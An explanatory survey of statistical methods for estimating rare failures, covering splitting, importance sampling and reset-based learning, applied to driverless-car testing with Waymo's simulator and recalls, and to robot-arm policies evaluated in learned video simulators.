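Take two simulated aircraft that collide once in 100 million rollouts, with the distance between them as the score. The testers set eight levels, each a smaller distance than the last and the eighth a collision, so that one in ten of the rollouts that reach a level goes on to reach the next. They run 1,000 rollouts from the beginning. About 100 reach the first level, and the simulator saves its complete state each time. The testers then start 1,000 new rollouts from those saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and about 100 of them reach the second level. After eight stages,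 they multiply the eight observed fractions to estimate the chance of a collision:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100 million

The saved state must contain everything the simulator needs to continue, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies for simulated communication networks. The simulation must also involve some randomness after the restart, or every copy would repeat the same path.

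In the idealized case that *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) analyses, the stages are independent and the final estimate is unbiased. Its precision is easy to calculate. The relative variance of an estimate is its variance divided by the square of the true value. For one stage, with a true fraction of 0.1 and 1,000 rollouts, it is:

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

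When independent estimates are multiplied and their errors are small, their relative variances approximately add up. Eight stages therefore give 8 × 0.009 = 0.072, which corresponds to a typical error of about 27%. For plain random testing with M full rollouts, the relative variance is about 10⁸/M. Equal precision requires:

M = 10⁸ / 0.072 ≈ 1.4 billion

In this idealized case, 8,000 partial rollouts are worth 1.4 billion full ones.

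Real tests fall short of this because the calculation assumes every restart begins from an independent and representative state at its level. The 1,000 restarts share about 100 saved states, and by the last stage many rollouts may descend from the same few ancestors. The score can also be misleading, because two aircraft 500 metres apart may be flying side by side or straight at each other. If head-on approaches are rare at an early level and the sample contains none, the later stages may never produce a collision.

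Testers don't have to know good levels in advance. An adaptive version of splitting repeatedly discards the rollouts that have come least close to failure and replaces them with new ones that have come closer. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove that, under ideal resampling, the estimate remains unbiased however many rollouts are discarded at each step. The method in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) saves effort by combining detailed simulations with simplified ones. On a small test problem, its errors were lower than those of random testing and of subset simulation, a close relative of splitting.

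Testers need a score that measures how close a trial came to failure. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no verdict, which does not distinguish a near miss from a clear pass, so they did not use subset simulation. The height of the humanoid's head probably changes little until the body is already toppling, so it may not work well as a score. Many failures of AI systems have no obvious measure of closeness. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning a score from data, and its examples include attacks on language models' safety rules. A learned score removes the need for a hand-made one, but it could miss unfamiliar failures, as a failure predictor can.

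### What resets make learnable

Resets can also help a program, such as an adversary, learn to cause failures. The relevant theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. An adversary earns reward when the victim fails.

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) prove that a learner that can return to any state it has already visited can find a nearly optimal policy in a manageable number of rollouts, even when there are enormously many possible states. The proof assumes that different policies don't lead to wildly different sets of states, and that the learner's candidate formulas for the value of each action include the correct one. Resets help because the learner can take the same action from the same state many times and average the results to tell whether a good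 result came from the action or from luck.

Known methods without resets need stronger assumptions. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no such method can work with these two assumptions alone, but they list the question as an open problem. Their main algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Their more practical algorithm needs stronger assumptions, and its guarantee is very loose. Halving the permitted error multiplies the guaranteed number of rollouts by about 8,000.

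Some learners need more than resets to states they have already visited. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) consider a learner that has a list of candidate policies but no formulas for the value of actions. They prove that neither resets nor starting from a well-chosen spread of states makes the problem manageable in general, but that the two together do when complicated observations, such as camera images, reflect a small number of underlying situations. For failure search, this suggests that saved states are most useful when testers also have some idea which of them lead towards failure.

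### The rollouts that remain

These methods need fewer rollouts, but still many. If a real humanoid took five minutes per attempt, including picking it up after a fall, 33 attempts would take less than three hours. Estimating its failure rate with 15,000 weighted attempts would take 52 days. The 200,000 rollouts behind the predictor would take almost two years, so the approach is practical for such a robot only if most of those rollouts run in a simulator.

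He and colleagues tried a predictor on a real robot arm that had to pick up a banana and put it down elsewhere. They trained it on only 99 labelled attempts, which was feasible because the original policy failed about 11% of the time. An arm that failed once in a thousand attempts would probably have produced no failures in those 99. They then ran 50 weighted trials and estimated that their improved system failed 3.7% of the time. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials amounted to about 12 equally weighted ones. That measure can understate the precision of a failure rate when most failures have small weights, but He and colleagues also describe their estimates as imprecise.

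Splitting is even harder to use outside a simulator. Engineers already use importance sampling to speed up simulated traffic tests for driverless cars, and on a test track they could stage dangerous situations more often. But splitting would require resetting the scene hundreds of times to the exact moment of a near miss, which is impossible with real traffic.

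## Driverless cars: test miles, simulated crashes and failures in service

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Google's 55 self-driving cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so Google's record was too short to show whether its cars were more or less deadly than human drivers.

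Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and put the human death rate into the formula for failure-free trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the result holds only if none of them has a fatal crash in that time.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. After x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. If a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that it was lower would take about 11 billion miles, according to the formula for comparing two systems.

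A larger fleet can complete the test miles sooner. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had 4,488 cars in November 2026. At RAND's assumed pace, those cars could drive 275 million miles in a little over three months. But a fleet of that size is already carrying passengers through ordinary traffic, so the public is exposed to the risk before testers have measured it.

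### Simulated traffic that causes trouble

A simulator can run many cars at once, and its crashes hurt nobody. But if it faithfully copies ordinary traffic, fatal crashes will be as rare in the simulator as on the road. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this rarity also makes it hard to train a program to find crashes. A neural network learns by averaging, over many moments of driving, how a small change to the network would affect the result. Uneventful moments add only noise to this average. Suppose one moment in a million is dangerous and the noise is about equally large in every moment. Setting the contribution of the uneventful moments to zero then leaves the average unchanged and reduces its variance at least a million-fold, so a network that includes them needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. The dangerous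 moments also have to include near misses, because the network must learn what avoids a crash as well as what causes one.

Importance sampling can make dangerous moments more common in simulation, but every nearby driver keeps making choices, and each choice multiplies the weight that corrects for the altered sampling by another factor. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, most earlier tests of this kind covered only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

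One solution is to leave the surrounding traffic alone until a dangerous moment arises. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how such a simulator works. It needs a stand-in for the car under test, usually a simple driving model. For each manoeuvre that a neighbouring driver could make, the program estimates Q, the chance that the stand-in will crash as a result. It also needs φ, the probability that a human driver would make that manoeuvre. It then chooses the manoeuvre with probability:

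ψ = Q × φ / V

V, the sum of Q × φ over all the available manoeuvres, is the chance of a crash from this moment in ordinary traffic. When V is zero, the program lets the neighbouring vehicles drive normally.

Suppose that in some situation a neighbouring car cuts in sharply once in 10,000 times, and the stand-in then crashes half the time. If the neighbouring car stays in its lane, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000. V is then about 0.00006, and the program makes the car cut in five times out of six. About 42% of the simulated runs now end in a crash, roughly 7,000 times the usual rate. To correct for this, the testers weight each crash after a cut-in by φ/ψ, or 0.00012.

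The program still has to learn Q, and crashes are rare in the data it learns from. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic by removing uneventful moments from the simulated record and joining the dangerous ones together. The learner can then trace a crash back through far fewer events to the manoeuvre that led to it. They reported that their method evaluated a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated traffic did. They also drove a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one while a computer simulated the surrounding vehicles, so they could stage the same dangerous manoeuvre repeatedly without risking a real collision.

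If the speed-up applied to RAND's figure, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Feng and colleagues measured crashes, not deaths. The track tests also used a real car on real roads but simulated the traffic. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, cannot detect simulated vehicles, so the testers had to supply the traffic to the car's software by other means. The experiment was therefore probably a better test of the car's decisions than of its ability to detect other vehicles.

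The corrected crash rate also depends on how well the testers know how often drivers do certain things in ordinary traffic. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the testers believe, the estimated number of crashes from cutting in will be ten times too low. Dangerous behaviour by other drivers can be very rare (Liu and Feng give one in a million as an example), and few data sets will contain enough such events to measure their frequency well.

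Yang and colleagues warn that a poor stand-in can also lead testers to underestimate the crash rate. If it copes with a manoeuvre that the real car cannot handle, the program will estimate Q at zero and hardly ever try that manoeuvre. The researchers used several stand-ins and adjusted the mixture as results came in from the car under test. In simulated overtaking scenes, this was more efficient than either ordinary traffic or the earlier method with a single stand-in. It still cannot find a weakness that none of the stand-ins shares, and a program that controls only other vehicles' manoeuvres will not discover how a car responds to a misplaced traffic cone.

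### From the simulator to the track

To learn whether simulated failures are real, testers can use paired trials, running the same test once in the simulator and once in reality. A failure that occurs only in the simulator is a false alarm, and one that occurs only in reality is a missed failure. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a car running Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their simulator was hand-built, meaning that people had written its rules and physics. It contained a detailed copy of part of a California test site, made from laser scans and photographs.

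They studied a single situation, in which a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The simulator varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper was 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the limit required little clearance in front of the car but more at the sides.

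Two percent of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven of the simulated cases on the track, two to five times each, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in the simulator | Closest distance in the simulator | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
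| Safe, with settings near unsafe cases | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Safe, with settings near unsafe cases | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Safe, with settings near unsafe cases | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Both cases that had failed in the simulator also failed on the track, in five of their eight runs. In one of these runs the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in the simulator, one was unsafe because the car came within 1.94 metres instead of the predicted 5.85.

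These samples are small. Even if all the runs were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 24% to 91%, and one out of 15 with a true share as high as 32%.

The repeated runs also show that one paired trial can mislead. In the case with the missed failure, the car came within 5.73 and 6.36 metres of the pedestrian in the other two track runs, close to the prediction. If Fremont and colleagues had run this case only once, they might have judged the simulator either excellent or dangerously wrong. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one had, so the simulator was usually too pessimistic, but it still missed a near collision.

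Some of the variation arose because the platform could not start automatically at the chosen time, so somebody had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers therefore took the pedestrian's timing from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The real and simulated cars still differed by about 5 to 11 at the worst moment, and by about 1 on average over the drive, on a measure that counts one metre and one second equally. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight slope.

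Even the five simulations with identical settings differed by up to 3.7 on the worst-moment measure. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

Fremont and colleagues also looked for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it wavered between giving way and going first. A simulator with unrealistic camera images might reproduce the wavering but not the detection failure.

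On the track, eight people spent half a day setting up the scene and another half day completing about 25 runs. At that pace, 1,294 track runs would have taken another 26 working days after the initial setup. If 2% of real runs were unsafe, as in the simulator, testers picking cases at random would need about 150 track runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The researchers used the simulator to choose cases and saw several failures in eight runs. A simulator can be useful for finding failures even if it gives many false alarms, because testers can identify them with a few extra track runs. Missed failures are harder to correct, since testers have little reason to take a case to the track if it looks safe in simulation.

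### Waymo's billions of virtual miles

Waymo uses simulation on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it said that its software had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds. It also announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator, which is a model trained on recorded data to predict what follows an action. Waymo built the simulator by adapting Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind had trained on a vast collection of videos. The adapted model produces lidar data as well as camera images.

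Developers can also simulate a drive by reconstructing a recorded scene, but the picture tends to break down when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because the cameras did not record what was there. The learned model fills in the missing parts. Waymo's engineers can take a real event and simulate what would have happened if the car had not given way. They can also rearrange roads and other road users, change the weather with a written instruction, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene for the car's sensors.

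This lets them create events that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Such scenes are also the hardest to check. If no Waymo car has encountered an elephant, nobody can compare the simulated lidar data with real data. A simulated flood may look convincing on screen but reflect laser light differently from real water, and the car might react to the difference.

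Waymo's announcement included no accuracy figures, such as how often a simulated drive ends like the corresponding real one, or how many false alarms and missed failures the model produces. The company may well have such figures, since it has millions of miles of recordings for comparison. It did say that long simulations are harder to keep stable, and that it had developed a more efficient version of the model for them.

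Billions of simulated miles cannot replace RAND's 275 million real ones unless the simulator's accuracy has been measured. If half of all fatal crashes begin in situations that a simulator leaves out, testers will estimate half the true death rate, even if the simulator reproduces everything else perfectly. More simulated miles will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Such gaps matter less in a search for failures, because testers need to find only one.

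### Failures on the road

Waymo has recalled its software over several failures that emerged in service on public roads. In such a recall, Waymo, which owns all the cars, either updates their software or restricts where they may drive, usually without sending them to a garage.

| Recall | Cars | Events reported | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | A federal investigation, after Waymo had begun work on the problem |
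| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | At least 13, including 12 that led to citations | Monitoring of cars in service |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1, on April 20 | An empty car that drove into flood water |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13, from April 11 to May 18 | Cars that entered closed roads in Arizona and California |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, from October 1 to November 9 | Further cars in closed lanes |
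| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | – | Cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic |

Waymo was already updating its software to deal with chains and gates when NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened its investigation in May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The new software did not reach the whole fleet until the end of December, and the collisions continued in the meantime. None of them caused an injury.

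The school-bus failure began with a software change in August 2025, when Waymo altered how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, this feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, as if it were in the way, while the bus still had its stop sign out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to September 22, about a week after the software had reached most of the fleet. No collisions resulted. Waymo could in principle have caught this fault by running the new software through recordings of earlier encounters with school buses, which were still valid tests because the buses had not changed.

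The flood is the closest match between a published simulation and a later failure. Two months after Waymo showed its simulation of a submerged cul-de-sac, one of its cars came to flood water on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected the water, recognized that it might be impassable, and slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). So the car's sensors were not the main problem. A simulation with perfectly realistic water might still have missed this failure if Waymo's engineers had tested only slow residential streets. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

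The construction-zone failures had more than one cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past signs for closed ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some had failed to recognize the construction zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) published the account of a passenger whose car went down the closed lane at about 70 miles per hour. Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software and began resuming service on June 25.

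From October 1, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again. On November 9, three drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Soon afterwards, another tried to get around a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard" to the public, which was based on repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the response to hand signals before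 it filed the recall, but still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane failure at the end of November.

The 13 spring events took place over 38 days, and the 11 autumn events over 40. The autumn events show that the June update left a serious weakness in place. The counts do not show whether the update made such failures less frequent, because the fleet had grown in between and the number of freeway miles may have changed too. Waymo must have had some evidence that the new software was ready, but that evidence did not predict what happened in October.

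It is not publicly known whether Waymo had simulated any of these situations before they occurred on the road. Its reports on the four recalls from May 2025 to June 2026 did not mention simulation. Its published examples of simulation include a flooded cul-de-sac, which shows only that it could simulate some kind of flood. They also include fast freeway traffic but no closed freeway lane, although Waymo's engineers can change road layouts in the simulator.

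A car's failure to stop at the cones on a closed ramp could have several explanations. If nobody had simulated a closed ramp, the engineers need better ways to think of situations to test. If the simulated car stopped at the cones and the real one did not, the problem is in the simulator. The simulated car may also have failed, and the repair may have been incomplete, in which case neither more scenarios nor a better simulator would have been enough. Go researchers can tell such cases apart by replaying the losing position, but doing the same for these cars requires recordings that belong to Waymo.

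### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's safety record looks much better when measured by injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also reported 95% fewer serious crashes.

This is strong evidence about the failure rate because the miles and outcomes come from ordinary service, not simulation. Injuries are also common enough to count. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would have had about 208 reported injuries over that distance. But the cars can have a low injury rate and still have dangerous weaknesses. Waymo reported no injuries from the collisions with gates, the school-bus events or the closed lanes in autumn, so these failures barely affect the comparison.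 A worker standing in one of those lanes might have been hurt. Other events did cause harm, including one in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the resulting investigation, which began in January 2026.

Waymo's 270 million miles is just short of the 275 million in RAND's calculation for deaths. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. With no deaths in crashes involving its cars, Waymo could claim with almost 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death counts in this comparison because RAND's human rate also includes deaths in crashes where some of the drivers were blameless. With one death,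 the confidence falls to about 79%, and a second would reduce it to about 56%. Reaching 95% would take about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

The human figure is also an imperfect match because it covers all American roads and every type of vehicle, while Waymo operates mostly in cities. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcyclists die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and increase the number of miles Waymo needs.

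RAND's calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Waymo changed its software many times during those 270 million miles, and the August 2025 update shows that a new version can introduce a failure. If a version has driven ten million miles without a death, its death rate could still, on that evidence alone, be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. By contrast, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate below the human average. Testers can therefore check a new version for a large rise in injuries fairly quickly, but Waymo would probably replace it before they had enough miles to judge its death rate.

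## Robot arms: a video model in place of the laboratory

Waymo announced its learned simulator without figures for how closely it matches real driving. Such figures exist for robot arms, because an arm at a table can attempt most tasks hundreds of times, though slowly. Several groups have run the same policies in a learned simulator and on real robots and compared the success rates.

### Why real trials are slow

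Most of this work concerns general-purpose policies, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and return the robot's next movements. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing one of them, OpenVLA, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 rollouts. That is 2.4 minutes per rollout, during which somebody has to watch the arm, judge the result and put everything back. The objects never return to exactly the same places, so no two policies face quite the same test. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) notes that the robots also wear out.

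Measuring a success rate of 90% to within about two percentage points takes 1,030 trials by NVIDIA's calculation, or 41 hours at OpenVLA's pace. A general-purpose policy also has to work across many tasks, objects and rooms, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) gives the number of combinations as a main reason why testing such policies is so expensive.

Automation can remove some of the labour. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses AutoEval, a pair of real test stations where a second policy restores the scene after each trial. Such a policy can close a drawer but can't repair a broken cup. Other scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as a robot handling a knife beside somebody's hand.

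Hand-built simulators avoid these problems, but the usual ones are poor predictors of how general-purpose policies perform on real robots. Jain and colleagues further trained five policies on data from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and ran 4,500 rollouts with each. Nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although on a real arm they ranged from good to poor. Jain and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the gap in appearance and physics between such simulators and the real world. Closing that gap by hand, one scene at a time, can take months.

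### How the video model stands in for the world

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from written descriptions. They trained it further on recordings of robots at work until it could generate the images that would follow from the current camera images and a planned series of robot positions.

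A test begins with a real scene, photographed by the robot's four cameras. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and returns one second of movement. The video model then generates what the four cameras would record if the robot moved that way. The policy receives the generated images as if they were real, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person watches the clip and decides whether the robot did the job. The policy issues 50 commands per second, so an eight-second episode contains about 400.

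Testers can start any number of policies from the same scene by reusing the opening photographs. But a photograph does not record how heavy or slippery an object is, so the video model has to infer this from its training. The model's errors also affect the rest of the test. If it draws a cup slightly out of place, the policy reaches for the wrong spot, and the next images start from that mistake.

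Ma and colleagues studied what makes such a simulator reliable. They collected 324,000 generated segments, joined them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and had people compare the outcomes with real runs. They found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long episode mattered more than producing realistic images. For example, a realistic clip is a bad test if the gripper closes when the policy's command was to keep it open.

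### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually compare simulated and real success rates with two measures. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. With R for a policy's real success rate, S for its simulated rate and a bar for the average over all policies, it is:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and a value near 0 means there is no linear relationship. Any rising line counts, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

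The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious a simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, testers find the others that the simulator misranks relative to it, and record the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. They average these differences over all the policies. A score of zero means that the simulator ranks every policy correctly.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The correlation between real and predicted rates is 0.91. The simulator swaps the second and third policies, whose real rates differ by 0.05, so the rank violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Both values look good, although every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low. The simulator is still useful to a developer who only wants to pick the best policy, but not to anyone who needs the failure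 rate.

Both measures also depend on which policies are tested. One very good policy and one very bad one can produce a high correlation even if the simulator's scores don't distinguish the others.

### Eight policies in the Veo simulator

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers varied the positions of the objects, the clutter around them and the backdrop. They also rephrased the instructions, misspelled them, translated them, or made them more or less specific, which produced 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

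In these ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they had a strong linear correlation with the real rates. The real rates are uncertain too. With 80 trials, a success rate near half has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so even the real trials were too few to establish the order of closely matched policies.

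The researchers then altered the scenes. They asked an image-editing model to change the overhead photograph, and a second version of Veo produced matching views for the other three cameras. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background
- an unfamiliar soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction
- a larger soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a teacup

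To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt its performance least, a new background more, and a new object most. The real trials showed the same order. Across the kinds of change, the predicted and real results had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06.

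A correlation over four kinds of change is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about one time in 14. The rank violation also means that the simulator ranked at least one pair of conditions in the wrong order. Swapping two conditions whose real rates differed by 12 points would be enough to produce it, and the two sizes of toy are the most likely pair. But the simulator got the broad order right, which helps developers decide what data to collect next.

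The team also compared five of the policies separately for each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for new backgrounds and distracting toys. With new objects, all five did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The clips also helped explain some failures in a way that a success rate alone could not. When the researchers told the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana instead. In many of the failures with new objects, the policy similarly reached for something familiar instead of following the instruction.

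### Unsafe acts found on video

The most interesting use for failure search is in scenes that would be dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated image-request pairs and had a language model discard the unsuitable ones. Each remaining scene contained a hazard, and working out how to act safely required both the image and the request. Each request was also ambiguous, for example by not specifying which of two bottles to pick up. The researchers left out requests that are clearly dangerous from the wording alone, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can refuse those without a rollout.

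In one scene, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!", and a person's hand was near the block. The simulated robot reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the task was to close a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The robot shut the lid without moving the scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

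These failures are real, and they were found without putting anybody's hand at risk. But the study does not report how many scenes the simulator flagged as unsafe, or how many of those the team tried to reproduce, so the examples don't show whether the simulator is nearly always right or mostly raises false alarms. Checking the flagged scenes with props removes false alarms, as on the car test track, but it doesn't catch dangerous scenes that looked safe on video.

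The video model also made visible errors. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. Contact with small objects was especially hard to simulate. Such errors may partly explain why predicted success rates were too low, since an object that appears or moves by itself can ruin a good attempt. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the model could not yet generate consistent views from several cameras for a minute or more. This rules out testing slow jobs and accidents that take time to develop, such as a cup left near the edge of a table and knocked off later.

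### Evidence from other groups

Google DeepMind had built the policies, the video model and the test, so it matters whether similar simulators work elsewhere. One comes from Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, although Sherry Yang worked on both projects. They tested three published policies on 17 tasks, starting from photographs of real scenes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged the clips instead of people. *WorldGym*'s results, with ten trials per task, were close to the real ones:

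| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average gap is only 3.3 points. Agreement on individual tasks was weaker, with a correlation of 0.78, so some errors must have cancelled out in the totals. The order of the three policies was right, but only OpenVLA's lead is large enough to be meaningful. With 170 trials each, the 1.5-point difference between Octo and RT-1-X could easily be due to chance. Other researchers have since adopted the test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs the same 17 tasks in five video models, with a newer AI model as the judge.

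An earlier version gives more reason for caution. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared their learned simulator with the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality. Some of the learned simulator's training data came from OpenVLA's rollouts. Averaged over four groups of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO, but the learned simulator predicted 42%. Part of the shortfall may come from the judge, GPT-4o, which recognized only about four-fifths of the successes in a set of real-robot clips. The researchers then added random noise to OpenVLA's movements, which made the movements unlike anything in the training data.

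| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
| With slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues stress that the three noisy versions came out in the right order. But across all four rows, the simulator ranked a version that almost always failed above the original. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of 15 points on the 50%, so that ranking may be due to chance. The disappearance of a 58-point gap is much harder to explain by chance. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations.

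Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, took a narrower approach, training a small video model for each task on about 600 recorded episodes in which a person moved the robot around freely. Collecting the episodes took one person about six hours per task, and training took about 18 hours on a single processor. The simulator runs at 15 frames per second on a consumer graphics card, and its picture can stay coherent for more than ten minutes.

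The comparison between the simulator and real robots covered four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. Four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and in reality. The correlations between simulated and real results ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the four tasks. All 20 arrangements resembled the simulator's training data, so these results do not cover unfamiliar scenes.

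At OpenVLA's pace, testers could run about 150 real trials in six hours. A simulator of this kind therefore saves robot time only if they want many more trials than that, for example to compare dozens of training stages. They still need some real trials to check the simulator.

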